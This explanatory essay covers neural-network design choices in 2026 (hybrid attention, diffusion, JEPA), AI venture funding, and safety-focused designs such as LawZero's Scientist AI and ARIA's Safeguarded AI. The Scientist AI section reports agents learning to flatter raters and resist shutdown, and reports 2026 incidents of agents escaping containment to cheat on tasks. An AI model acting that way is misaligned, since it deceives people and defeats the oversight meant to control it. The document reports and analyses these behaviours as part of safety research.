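MiniMax, another Chinese company, had the opposite experience. It had released a hybrid model but went back to full attention for M2. In the company's explanation, *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?*, Sun says that small hybrids had looked as good as full attention on the standard tests of the time, but larger ones were clearly worse at reasoning that combines several steps. The team then devised a test for this weakness and improved the hybrid until it seemed to catch up, but they didn't know whether the improvement would hold in still larger models or what other weaknesses they had missed.

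Sun adds that harder tasks need far more compute before a difference between two designs can be distinguished from chance. The software for linear attention was also less mature than that for full attention. In theory, linear attention needs less compute than full attention once the text reaches a few thousand tokens, but engineers still had to solve several problems before users would see the benefit.

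MiniMax also tested sliding-window attention, in which most layers attend only to the most recent tokens. Raschka's *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes* reports mixed results on shorter tasks, but on a test with 128,000 tokens, full attention scored 90 and the mixed design scored 72. In an early attempt, the team had converted a partly trained model. Sun reports that the model's ways of finding earlier information had already formed by then, and further training could hardly change them. A lab that tests a new design by modifying its existing model may therefore underestimate the design.

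These results don't refute the ones from Moonshot and the Allen Institute, because MiniMax used a different kind of layer. Its linear attention lets old content fade but can't replace a particular entry, which Gated DeltaNet and Moonshot's version can do. Even so, a manager who had seen only MiniMax's results would have had good reason to stay with full attention. By May 2026, however, MiniMax itself was preparing to move from full attention to sparse attention in its next model, M3, according to VentureBeat's *MiniMax teases upcoming M3 model with new sparse attention mechanism*.

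### What the models of 2026 use

Machine learning researcher Sebastian Raschka keeps a public collection of model designs. In December 2026, Raschka's *Attention Mechanism Distribution* covered 138 entries, nearly all of them open-weight models. Of these, 31 (22%) are hybrids. Twenty-three combine attention with linear-attention layers, and the other eight combine it with Mamba or similar layers. Only one model, the 7-billion-parameter xLSTM, has no attention. The collection goes back to GPT-2 from 2019 and lists versions of a model separately, so it understates the share of hybrids among new releases. Tan and colleagues found a much higher share for 2026, partly because they also counted mixtures of different kinds of attention.

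Some of the largest open models are now mostly recurrent. Moonshot's Kimi K3, from July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. According to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, 69 of its 93 layers use the recurrent linear attention from Kimi Linear, and the other 24 use full attention. In November the company replaced those 24 with sparse attention and kept the 69 linear ones. Moonshot had tested the design in a model about one-sixtieth the size, so it had some evidence before committing to the expensive run.

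Kimi (2026), the company's announcement of K3, reports an efficiency gain of about 2.5 times over its previous model, but that figure includes the effects of better data and training methods as well as the new layers. It also reports that K3 trailed the best closed models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT 5.6 Sol.

Nvidia has made a similar choice with a 550-billion-parameter hybrid of Mamba and attention layers, described in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026). According to *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025), the company mixed the two to get Mamba-2's low memory use and attention's accurate recall.

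DeepSeek has kept attention but reduced the computation it requires. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), one kind of layer compresses each group of neighbouring tokens into a single entry, then attends to only a limited number of those entries. A second kind compresses the text much more heavily. Together they make it practical to process texts of a million tokens. A later model, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), uses a newer version of the same idea in 38 of its 40 layers.

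Anthropic, OpenAI and Google publish few details of the layers in their strongest models. The best systems of 2026 might be pure transformers, hybrids or something else, so their success is weak evidence for any one of these designs.

The transformer was not locked in, at least among open models. Researchers published the forerunner of Gated DeltaNet in 2021 and worked out how to train it efficiently on GPUs in 2024, and large companies adopted related layers within about a year. With more support, this might have happened a few years sooner. But the benefit was a saving of perhaps 1.8 times in data, equivalent to about five months of compute growth at the recent rate. That is a small loss compared with the three years or more that the field would have lost by staying with the LSTM.

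### Diffusion models and JEPA

Two other rivals change what a model learns to do, rather than how its layers work. One, the text diffusion model, refines a whole passage at once. Google DeepMind's experimental Gemini Diffusion, from May 2025, wrote nearly 1,500 tokens a second. In Google's tests, it did slightly better than a small conventional model, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, on a coding test (30.9% against 28.5%), but much worse on graduate-level science questions (40.4% against 56.5%).

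Diffusion may have an advantage when data runs short. Mihir Prabhudesai and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon found in 2025 that conventional models did better on small compute budgets, but that diffusion models overtook them when both were trained many times on the same limited text. Diffusion models kept learning from repetition long after conventional ones had stopped. This advantage would matter more if developers ran out of good new text while their compute kept growing.

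Yann LeCun's joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) is a more radical proposal. LeCun argues that predicting every word or pixel wastes effort on details that nobody could predict, so a JEPA model instead predicts an abstract summary of the missing part of its input. He has since founded a company to develop such models. Meta's V-JEPA 2, released in June 2025, learned from more than a million hours of video. After further training on less than 62 hours of robot recordings, it could plan movements for a robot arm. In laboratories that were not in its training data, the arm picked up and placed objects in 65–80% of attempts.

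These are good results for video and robotics, but they don't compare V-JEPA 2 with language models on the same tasks. V-JEPA 2 is also built from vision transformers, so if JEPA succeeds, it will replace the current way of training models but not necessarily the transformer.

### Language models and proof checkers

Large neural networks produced major new mathematics in 2026. On November 23, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a problem open since the late 1970s, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). The result implies that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute a quantity called the permanent of a matrix grows faster than any fixed power of the matrix's size.

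Both proofs came with versions for Lean, a program from the symbolic AI tradition that checks each step of a proof against the rules of logic. The language model finds the argument, and Lean rejects it if any step fails. Symbolic programs had occasionally solved open problems without a neural network, such as the Robbins conjecture in 1996, but they rarely found long, original proofs, which is the ability neural networks added.

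After such results, the claim that neural networks were a dead end is no longer plausible. Anyone who thinks they were the inferior choice now has to argue that another approach would have achieved as much sooner, more cheaply or more safely.

That argument is still open on data and cost. Olmo Hybrid was trained on up to 6 trillion tokens, while a child hears perhaps 100 million words by age 13. The child also learns from sight, touch and conversation, so the comparison is loose, but a 60,000-fold gap suggests that much more efficient ways of learning exist. Nobody has yet shown that any of the neglected approaches is one of them.

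Reliability is also a weak point. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the model had tried about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, so it made progress on about 9%. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), the company withdrew three of the manuscripts over a sign error. A checker like Lean can catch such errors in mathematics, but most work has no equivalent. For example, Kimi warns that K3 may make unexpected decisions on users' behalf when their instructions are ambiguous, which a proof checker would not detect.

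Success in mathematics is no evidence of safety either, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on its author's motives. An AI system that runs a company's computers, however, has to be trustworthy when nobody is checking.

### The bitter lesson

Rich Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) is the best-known argument that the winning methods won on merit. Sutton observed that AI researchers repeatedly built their own knowledge of a subject into their programs. This helped at first, but then progress stalled, and a more general method that could use more compute overtook those programs. His examples include chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. He concluded that researchers should concentrate on search and learning, the two methods that seem to keep improving as compute grows.

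Sutton's essay doesn't favour neural networks as such. The program that beat the world chess champion in 1997 relied on enormous searches through possible moves, a technique from symbolic AI. He also doesn't regard language models as a clear vindication of the essay. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he objected that they learn by imitating what people have written rather than from their own experience.

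The controlled comparisons support part of the lesson. Smith and colleagues cite it to explain why convolutional networks and vision transformers performed about equally well, since compute and data mattered more than the choice between two sensible designs. But the LSTM was also a general learning method, and it fell further behind the transformer as both received more compute. General methods differ in how much they gain from scale, and the essay gives no way to predict which will gain most.

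A design that never received a large budget can't appear among the winners, so its absence is no evidence against it. MiniMax's experience and the crossing curves show why small tests can't fully replace large ones. But this argument gives funders no reason to choose any particular design, because it could apply to thousands of bad ideas too.

The reply is also weaker for the transformer's close relatives, which have now been tested at large scale. The best of them improved on the transformer by a factor of only about two. More distant approaches remain mostly untested, because every rival in the controlled comparisons was a neural network that ran well on existing chips. Somebody would have to pay to develop a new chip before a design that needs one could be tested in a comparison like the xLSTM study.

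## Where the money went in 2025 and 2026

Venture investors put $258.7 billion into AI companies in 2025, or 61% of the world's venture capital, according to the OECD's *AI firms capture 61 percent of global venture capital in 2025* (2026). AI's share was 30% in 2022. These totals aren't broken down by approach, so they don't measure how much money went to the transformer. But a few companies received most of the money, and the two largest, OpenAI and Anthropic, mainly sell large language models.

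### A few very large deals

AI's share rose even faster in the United States. The American figures below come from NVCA (2026), the venture industry's trade association, and Dominguez's *Global VC Hits $698B Through Q3* (2026). The latest worldwide figure is from the data company Crunchbase, reported in International Business Times' *AI is Taking Almost Two Thirds of All Venture Funding* (2026).

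| | All venture investment | AI's share |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | $215 billion | 51% |
| United States, 2025 | $320 billion | 65% |
| United States, January to September 2026 | $516 billion | 83% |
| World, 2025 | $427 billion | 61% |
| World, July to September 2026 | $159 billion | 64% |

Half of American venture money in 2025 went to 0.05% of the deals, or roughly eight out of about 16,000, according to PitchBook and NVCA's *Q4 2025 PitchBook-NVCA Venture Monitor* (2026). In the first half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic raised $217 billion, 43% of venture money worldwide, as Riley (2026) reports in *Global venture funding hits record $510B in first half*. Funding was less concentrated in the third quarter, when a record 27 companies raised at least $1 billion each but together took only about a third of the total.

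These figures are rough. The accounting firm KPMG counted $170.9 billion for the third quarter, according to Financial News' *AI megadeals drive venture capital to $170.9bn in third quarter* (2026), compared with Crunchbase's $159 billion. The AI label is also broad. PitchBook and NVCA's *Q2 2026 PitchBook-NVCA Venture Monitor* (2026) applies it to the payments company Stripe and to Rippling, which sells personnel software. Some of the growth in AI's share may therefore come from ordinary software companies that have added AI features.

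The same report's figures can be used to check for crowding out. American deals under $100 million fell from 43.8% of the money in 2024 to 33.1% in 2025 and 12.5% in the first half of 2026. In dollars, those deals brought in about $94 billion in 2024, $106 billion in 2025 and $51 billion in the first half of 2026. Smaller companies as a group raised about as much as before, but their share fell because the giants grew. They may still be worse off if they have to compete with the giants for engineers and chips. The number of deals fell 23% worldwide, though the number of American companies raising venture money for the first time was heading for a record.

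### Suppliers who invest in their customers

Technology companies spend more on AI than venture investors do. According to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft made over $210 billion in capital investments in the third quarter of 2026. That was twice what all the world's AI start-ups raised that quarter. The four companies expected to invest $720–740 billion over the whole year. These totals include some spending unrelated to AI, such as Amazon's warehouses, but most of the money goes to data centres.

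Most of the transformer's rivals run on the same GPUs, so this spending helps large neural networks in general more than it helps any one design.

Some of the money also circulates between suppliers and customers. In November 2025 Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and Nvidia up to $10 billion. Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft, which would run on Nvidia's chips. In early 2026 OpenAI raised $122 billion in the largest private funding round in history. Two suppliers pledged about two-thirds of it, with $50 billion from Amazon, much of it subject to conditions, and $30 billion from Nvidia.

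Nvidia bought more than $40 billion of shares in AI companies in the first four months of 2026, according to *资本即产能* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网). The article also reports that corporate investors accounted for 87.9% of the value of American AI venture deals. That figure probably counts the full value of every deal a corporation joined, not just the corporation's own contribution. The article's figures warrant caution because it understates the size of SpaceX's stock market listing by a factor of about nine.

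A supplier can profit from an investment on which an ordinary investor would lose money. Suppose a chip company invests $10 billion in a lab, the lab spends it all on the company's chips, and those chips cost $3 billion to make. The chip company has exchanged $3 billion worth of production for shares priced at $10 billion, so it comes out ahead even if the shares lose two-thirds of their value. (This works only if it had chips to spare. If another customer would have paid $10 billion in cash for them, the investment really cost $10 billion.)

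A chip supplier such as Nvidia has a reason to prefer approaches that use a lot of compute. A lab whose method needed a tenth as many chips would bring in a tenth of the revenue, however promising its research. But the supplier has no particular reason to prefer language models, and Nvidia has also invested in several companies trying to replace them.

### Borrowed money

Large technology companies used to pay for most of their data centres out of profits. The spending now cuts into their cash flow, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, and they increasingly borrow. In October 2025 Meta arranged for funds run by the investment firm Blue Owl to own 80% of a $27 billion data centre project in Louisiana. Lenders supplied most of the money, and Meta will rent the buildings.

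Smaller data centre companies pay more to borrow. Dominguez cites an analysis by the newsletter Newcomer, which found that bonds of the data centre operator CoreWeave yielded 15%, while its business needed borrowing costs closer to 6%. Each billion dollars of new debt would cost $150 million a year in interest at 15%, compared with $60 million at 6%.

Lenders have less reason than shareholders to finance an unproven approach. A lender who charges 10% on a one-year loan, and gets nothing back if the borrower fails, needs the borrower to succeed at least 91% of the time to break even. An investor who could make a hundred times their money needs success only 1% of the time. Lenders usually recover something from a failed borrower, which lowers the 91% figure, but they still do best when demand is predictable. As debt pays for more of AI's growth, more of the money will come from lenders, who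 gain nothing extra from a breakthrough.

### Companies that depart from language models

Many of the best-funded alternatives involve world models, which are AI systems that learn to predict how an environment will change, including in response to actions. Fei-Fei Li, whose ImageNet collection helped win sceptics over to neural networks, emphasises space, light and physical objects, while LeCun emphasises an agent's ability to predict the consequences of its own actions. ABC News' *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026) quotes both complaining that people use the term "world model" loosely.

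The table lists ten companies that have proposed a different way of training models, a different kind of chip, or a combination of neural networks with symbolic AI.

| Company | Founders | Funding round | Proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ineffable Intelligence | David Silver, formerly of Google DeepMind | $1.1 billion, April 2026 | Learning by trial and error instead of from human text |
| AMI Labs | Yann LeCun, formerly of Meta, and others | $1.03 billion, March 2026 | World models that predict abstract summaries |
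| World Labs | Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, formerly of Google, and others | $1 billion, February 2026 | World models of three-dimensional space |
| Emulate | Jack Parker-Holder, Matthew McGill and Philip Ball, formerly of Google DeepMind | Up to $700 million, under discussion in September 2026 | World models |
| Unconventional AI | Naveen Rao, formerly of Intel and Databricks, and others | $475 million, December 2025 | Energy-saving chips inspired by the brain |
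| Flapping Airplanes | Ben Spector, Asher Spector and Aidan Smith | $180 million, January 2026 | Learning from much less data |
| Harmonic | Tudor Achim and Vlad Tenev | $120 million, November 2025 | Neural networks combined with the proof checker Lean |
| Inception | Stefano Ermon of Stanford and others | $50 million, November 2025 | Text diffusion |
| Aether AI | Biwei Huang of the University of California, San Diego | $20 million, June 2026 | World models based on cause and effect |
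| AUI | Ohad Elhelo and Ori Cohen | $20 million, November 2025 | Neuro-symbolic assistants |

In November 2025, after 12 years as Meta's chief AI scientist, LeCun told its chief executive that he was leaving. Investors in his company include Cathay Innovation, Greycroft, Jeff Bezos's investment firm and Nvidia. In *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026), he argues that language models are useful but will not lead to real intelligence, because a child learns more from watching the world than a chatbot can from text.

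LeCun usually estimates that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and takes in about 2 million bytes a second through the eyes, for a total of roughly 10¹⁴ bytes. That is about as much as all the text that trains a large language model. The comparison is fair in that text leaves out a lot of information. But each moment of vision is nearly identical to the one before, so a byte of visual data usually contains much less new information than a byte of text.

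World Labs' investors include the rival chipmakers Nvidia and AMD, and the design software company Autodesk, which contributed $200 million. Sequoia and Lightspeed led the investment in Silver's new company, Ineffable. Silver previously led the work on AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go by playing against itself. Ineffable aims to extend that kind of learning, called reinforcement learning, well beyond games.

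Emulate's founders left the team behind Genie, Google DeepMind's world model, and started the company in August 2026. A month later they were in talks with Index Ventures and Lightspeed to raise $700 million, according to Dina (2026), in *Former DeepMind world-model researchers' startup Emulate in talks to raise $700M*. They had not agreed on terms, and news reports differed on whether the company's valuation before the investment was $3 billion or $3.7 billion.

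Aether's founder is a university researcher who studies causality. Her company argues that models which only find patterns fail when conditions change, and that a model which represents cause and effect would need less data (Dina, 2026, *Aether AI raises $20mn to build causal world models*).

### How the sums compare

The nine completed rounds in the table total about $4 billion. OpenAI and Anthropic raised 54 times as much in the first half of 2026. If Emulate raises its full $700 million, the ratio falls to 46.

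The ratio is only a rough guide to how much each side spends on research. OpenAI and Anthropic spend revenue as well as the money they raise, and they use much of their compute to serve customers. Announced rounds can also include money that investors had already committed, such as $15 billion of Anthropic's $65 billion round in May 2026. The start-ups will take several years to spend their money. The table is a selection and leaves out smaller companies.

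Large companies also pay for alternatives. Google DeepMind built Genie and an experimental text diffusion model, and Meta paid for LeCun's early work on JEPA, the method behind AMI's models. The ratio excludes that spending and the $5 billion that Ilya Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence, raised in the third quarter of 2026. The company has kept its methods mostly secret, so outsiders can't tell how far they depart from the usual ones. Counting the $5 billion would cut the ratio from 54 to 24.

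The gap is smaller in China. Six young Chinese world-model companies raised about 9.7 billion yuan ($1.4 billion) in the first half of 2026, according to *上半年，VC们的钱一半投向了AI* (吴, 2026), an analysis of figures from the Chinese start-up database IT Juzi. The language-model companies DeepSeek, StepFun and Moonshot raised about 93 billion yuan, about ten times as much. The gap is smaller mainly because China's leading labs raise far less than OpenAI and Anthropic. China's world-model companies also raised less than AMI and World Labs.

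It may be more useful to ask whether the new companies have enough money to test their ideas. At the same price per chip, half of AMI's money would buy about 1,100 times as much compute as the whole xLSTM study used, enough for an experiment larger than any university group could run.

A billion dollars buys less AI training than it once did, though. AMI raised about eight times the $124 million that Anthropic raised in its first big round in 2021. But researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the cost of training the most expensive models had been growing about 2.4-fold a year. If that rate continued, training such a model cost about 80 times as much in 2026 as in 2021, so AMI started with about a tenth of what Anthropic had, relative to that cost. This matters most if world models, like transformers, become impressive only at a very large scale.

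### Who gets the money

Four founders in the table (LeCun, Silver, Li and Rao) had held senior AI posts at technology companies before their completed rounds. Their companies raised about 90% of the $4 billion, and the other five companies with completed rounds raised the remaining $390 million.

This is consistent with the evidence that early investors pay close attention to founders, and with the suggestion that a famous researcher can raise money even for an unfamiliar approach. AMI raised about 50 times as much as Aether, although both want to build world models and reject the idea that larger language models are enough. But the two companies may have asked for very different amounts, and LeCun has decades of results to show investors. Journalists also report on famous people's companies more often, so the table probably exaggerates their share.

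Flapping Airplanes is a partial exception. Its founders had not run a large laboratory, yet they raised $180 million from Sequoia, Index and Google's venture arm. Nisha Dua of BBG Ventures complains in the second-quarter *Venture Monitor* that in times of technological change, money follows "the same networks, the same founder archetypes, and the same pattern matching". Dua runs a fund that advertises a different strategy, so the complaint also promotes the fund.

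The venture firms choosing these founders have also become more concentrated. Five firms raised 73.1% of the new money for American venture funds in the first quarter of 2026, according to the *Q1 2026 PitchBook-NVCA Venture Monitor* (2026). One quarter can be unusual, but Lightspeed, Sequoia and Index each backed three of the ten companies in the table, so the list reflects fewer independent judgements than its length suggests.

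### How far the alternatives depart

Most of these companies want to change what neural networks learn from, rather than replace them. Even JEPA and text diffusion models have mostly used transformers so far. AlphaZero learned without human games, but it was still a neural network, and Google used 5,000 of its own TPUs to generate the games it learned from. Ineffable would probably need a lot of compute too.

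Harmonic and AUI, which combine symbolic methods with neural networks, together received $140 million, or 3.5% of the completed total. Unconventional AI is the only company in the table whose main aim is a different kind of chip, and it received 12%. These figures offer little encouragement to anyone pursuing an approach that needs neither neural networks nor matrix multiplication, though such approaches may lack funding because nobody has proposed a convincing one.

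World models may no longer be a neglected approach. 吴 describes them as the idea that China's early-stage investors agree on most. When several large investors and some of the field's most famous scientists back the same alternative within a year, they may be crowding into a second approach rather than exploring many.

### What this means for lock-in

Investors gave about a billion dollars each to several people who think the leading approach to AI is a dead end, some within months of starting a company. These people would have raised almost nothing if the field were strictly locked in, so their funding is strong evidence against strict lock-in, at least for approaches that suit existing chips.

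The success of language models may have made rival approaches easier to fund. Investors valued Ineffable at $5.1 billion in April 2026 and Anthropic at $965 billion in May, about 190 times as much. Even if later funding rounds halved an early investor's share of Ineffable, the investment would break even on average with about a 1% chance of matching Anthropic's valuation. Without such a large prize, a billion-dollar test of an unproven method would be much harder to justify. This also makes the rivals vulnerable, because a fall in the value of the leading labs would shrink the prize.

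Crowding can also push people towards alternatives. Louis Castricato studied language models for more than seven years before he left Brown University to found Overworld, a small company that builds world models for video games. He told the Associated Press that fundamental research on language models was over and that "now it's just applications". His decision resembles the third team's choice in the racing example, where the team takes the neglected line because the popular one is full.

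These companies may not stay independent. In October 2026, Amazon was in talks to buy Decart, which makes video and world models that respond in real time, and Nvidia was in talks to buy the AI lab Reflection, according to PitchBook's *Reflection, Decart keep AI M&A train rolling* (2026). A large owner could give an alternative approach the compute it needs to reach full scale, but it could also reduce the approach to a feature of its existing products or drop it when priorities change.

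## Who pays for designs proposed as safer

Investors gave LeCun and Silver about a billion dollars each because a better way to build AI could be enormously profitable. A design whose main advantage is safety offers them less, since much of the benefit would go to people who never buy the product. Two of the most prominent proposals of this kind have therefore relied on governments and donors. They are Scientist AI, from the Canadian non-profit LawZero, and Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA).

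### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, one of the neural network researchers CIFAR supported in the 2000s, launched LawZero in June 2025. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, he blames much of the misbehaviour of AI agents on how companies train them. A model first learns to imitate text by people who had goals. Developers then reward it for completing tasks and for giving answers that human raters like. The model may then learn to flatter its raters, or to resist being shut down because it can't finish a task once it is off. Several incidents in 2026, in which agents escaped their containment to cheat on tasks, fit this account, which Bengio offers as a set of hypotheses.

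Scientist AI would be built around the Predictor, a neural network that estimates how likely a statement is to be true. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) explains how its training would differ from a chatbot's. If an advertisement contains the sentence "this drug is safe", the training data would record only that the manufacturer wrote it. The Predictor would have to estimate separately, from all the evidence, how likely it is that the drug is safe. This training is meant to make the model explain what people say instead of imitating them.

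Developers would also never reward the Predictor for what happens after someone uses its answers. They would score it only against a fixed set of data, and could not choose between two versions by how well each had worked after release. Training would therefore give the Predictor no direct incentive to steer events.

A separate program, which people can read and audit, would take any actions. Before each one it would ask the Predictor about a specified harm, and it would hold back if

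ln[p₁/(1 − p₁)] − ln[p₀/(1 − p₀)] > α

Here p₁ is the predicted probability of the harm if the system acts, p₀ is the probability if it doesn't, and α is a limit that people set. If acting would raise the risk from 0.1% to 1%, the left side is about 2.3.

Training might still happen to produce a Predictor that hides dangers. Bengio and colleagues prove, under stated conditions, that the probability of this is at most C × R. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among those that fit the data about equally well, before training favours any of them. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a million and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most 0.1%. If C were a million, the limit would be 100%, which guarantees nothing.

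The proof doesn't supply either number. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because a disaster would require many coordinated wrong answers, and that C is small because training never rewards them. Suppose a harmful plan has ten steps and the Predictor has a 1% chance of missing the danger in each. If the errors are independent, the chance that it misses all ten is one in 10²⁰. If one false belief causes all ten errors, the chance is still 1%. The argument is therefore more convincing about accidental deception than about a shared blind spot, and the guarantee excludes honest mistakes caused by too little data or compute.

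Bengio and colleagues also exclude misuse, malicious queries and the safety of agents built on top of the Predictor. A network's stated reasons may also not match its internal calculations. The design would make the Predictor spell out intermediate claims in ordinary language and check that their probabilities are consistent, but they accept that this could miss beliefs the network can't put into words. They specify what relabelling the data must achieve but don't give a finished method for doing it. *AI Safety* (2026) treats Scientist AI as one useful layer that needs independent checks around it.

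LawZero started with about $30 million from donors. A grant from the Gates Foundation brought the total to more than $35 million, according to The Logic's *Gates Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research*. In September 2026 Canada and Germany promised up to C$300 million, or roughly US$215 million, according to LawZero (2026). If they pay all of it, governments will have supplied about 86% of LawZero's money. The full government sum would be about a fifth of what LeCun's company raised in one round.

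The new money will pay for researchers, a Berlin office and dedicated computers in Canada. *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (Riehl, 2026) quotes LawZero's explanation that it is a non-profit to protect itself from market and government pressure. Protection from government pressure is harder to maintain when two governments provide most of its budget.

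### Safeguarded AI

ARIA launched Safeguarded AI in 2024 with £59 million. The original aim was a "gatekeeper", which would let an AI system's output affect the world only if it came with a mathematical guarantee of safety. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* describes the parts this requires: a mathematical model of how the surroundings behave (the world model), a definition of acceptable behaviour (the specification), and evidence checkable by a simple program (the certificate).

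For example, suppose an AI system manages a stock of vaccine. In the world model, the stock rises by one crate each week with probability 2/3 and falls by one with probability 1/3. The specification requires the chance of ever running out to be below 0.1%. The AI system offers the function V(x) = (1/2)ˣ as its certificate, where x is the number of crates. V is never negative, it equals 1 when the stock is empty, and its expected value next week is the same as its value now:

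(2/3)(1/2)ˣ⁺¹ + (1/3)(1/2)ˣ⁻¹ = (1/2)ˣ

For any function with these properties, the chance of ever running out is at most the function's current value. With ten crates, that value is 1/1,024, just under the limit. Finding such a function for a power grid could be extremely hard, but checking one is much easier, so people would need to trust only the checker, not the AI system.

They would also need to trust the world model. If the stock really rises in 55% of weeks instead of 67%, the chance of running out is about 13%, even though every step of the proof is correct. *AI and World Models* (2026) points out that any proof of safety depends on a world model, and that Scientist AI has the same problem. Bengio and colleagues define safety relative to what the available evidence implies, which may differ from the truth.

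The method already works for some software. In an earlier DARPA programme, software with proofs of correctness ran on real machines, including a helicopter, and withstood sustained attacks by testers. But writing the proofs took so much effort that few projects could do it.

In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the programme's main investment in machine learning, £18 million set aside to develop AI systems that could use its mathematical tools. David Dalrymple, then the programme director, says in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he would probably have chosen none of the applicants, because he expected frontier models to gain most of the necessary abilities anyway. A year later Anthropic and OpenAI released computer-checked proofs of VP ≠ VNP, which support his forecast, at least for pure mathematics.

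ARIA moved the £18 million into the tools themselves. Ammann, who has since become programme director, says the programme also changed course because timely international agreement on gatekeepers now looks less likely. The programme, due to end in 2027, now concentrates on making software and infrastructure more secure, starting with cybersecurity. It is developing tools for AI agents to use, rather than showing that powerful AI should operate only behind a gatekeeper. Frontier labs build the best of those agents.

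### The main payers

The largest philanthropic funder of AI safety is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Stephen McAleese's overview of AI safety funding, first published in 2023, puts Coefficient Giving's total spending on AI safety at about $336 million, including about $46 million for 2023. That total was about 12% of everything it had given.

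| Payer | Announced funding | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Canada and Germany | Up to C$300 million (2026) | LawZero |
| ARIA | £59 million (from 2024) | Safeguarded AI |
| Open Philanthropy | About $40 million (2025) | One round of grants for technical safety research |
| UK AI Security Institute and partners | £15 million (2025) | The Alignment Project, which funds research on keeping advanced AI under control |
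| OpenAI | $10 million (2023) | Grants to outside safety researchers |

The table lists individual commitments, so it doesn't show each payer's share of the total. It also leaves out frontier labs' spending on their own safety teams, which is unpublished and may be the largest amount of all. Researchers can't rely on that money. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the compute it had secured to a team working on how to control superhuman AI. It disbanded the team less than a year later, and *Fortune* reported that the team had never received its promised share.

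The funders and advisers of these projects overlap. ARIA, Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business all supported the Alignment Project when it began. Bengio is one of the project's advisers (Government of Canada, 2025) and has also advised Safeguarded AI. LawZero's first donors included Jaan Tallinn, Open Philanthropy, which Moskovitz funds, and Eric Schmidt's foundation, Schmidt Sciences. Tallinn, Moskovitz and Schmidt all invested in Anthropic in 2021. So a stake in a leading lab doesn't necessarily stop a patron from funding an alternative, but the field has fewer independent judges than its list of funders suggests.

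### How the payers choose

Open Philanthropy said it looked for problems that are important, neglected and possible to make progress on. Under a policy it called hits-based giving, it was willing to back projects with more than a 90% chance of failure if success would be valuable enough. That policy should favour unusual designs, and Open Philanthropy's early grant to LawZero is consistent with this.

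ARIA looks for work that is unlikely to happen without its help, so it dropped machine learning research that it thought companies would do anyway. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, defended the LawZero money partly as an investment in Canadian technology and independence, a reason that would apply to many other Canadian AI projects. Google DeepMind gives more weight to work that already has experimental support or seems necessary to reduce risk (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*). The first criterion puts new designs at a disadvantage because nobody has built them at scale.

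Some evidence suggests that these preferences affect what researchers study. Oscar Delaney and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy examined 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They found few or no papers on designing AI to be safe from the start, and saw little reason to expect the companies to do much more of this research. Open Philanthropy listed 21 research areas in its 2025 grant round. Most involved studying or controlling existing kinds of models, but Open Philanthropy also invited theoretical work and more ambitious proposals.

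Neither example shows that the money caused the choice, since researchers also study language models because people use them and because experiments on them give quick results. ARIA's cancellation is the clearest case of a funder changing the direction of research, since one decision ended a line of work just before applications closed. Someone could measure the effect more generally by comparing what researchers went on to study after narrowly winning or narrowly losing safety grants.

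### DeepMind's argument about the leading approach

Shah and colleagues base Google DeepMind's safety plan on the assumption that the current approach will continue to dominate. One reason they give is its "first mover advantage" in capital and expertise. The compute for the largest training runs had grown about fourfold a year for 14 years, and companies had committed to data centres that a different approach couldn't use as efficiently. Universities and companies had also trained a large workforce in the relevant skills. AI courses on Coursera had 6.8 million enrolments in 2023.

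They add that continued progress weakens the incentive to fund anything else. Alternatives are riskier and take longer to pay off, and switching could leave companies with expensive equipment they no longer need. They also knew of no alternative close to being competitive.

They acknowledged that rising costs also make cheaper alternatives more attractive. If a training run costs $1 billion and the cost grows 2.4-fold a year, a method that saves 10% is worth $100 million now and about $1.4 billion in three years. They still expected the current approach to attract the vast majority of research investment, and funding in 2026 has matched that expectation. Rising costs also do little for safety, because they give companies a reason to look for a cheaper design but not a safer one.

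Shah and colleagues define the current approach broadly enough, as learning and search that use growing amounts of compute and data, to include the transformer's rivals and most of the world-model companies. Scientist AI would largely count too, because its Predictor is a neural network that learns from large amounts of data, so LawZero can use ordinary chips and hire people with ordinary machine learning skills. Scientist AI's disadvantage comes more from what companies have learned about training and selling agents. A system that hardly learned from data would face the current approach's full first-mover advantage.

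### When safety work strengthens the leader

Google DeepMind's plan, by Shah and colleagues, focuses on methods that developers can add to their current training process at short notice. They think very capable AI could plausibly arrive by 2030, in which case a design that takes ten years to develop would be too late. They say that many of their plans would no longer be appropriate if another approach replaced the current one. They also support some slower research, including mathematical methods for proving that software is safe, but not as part of the main plan.

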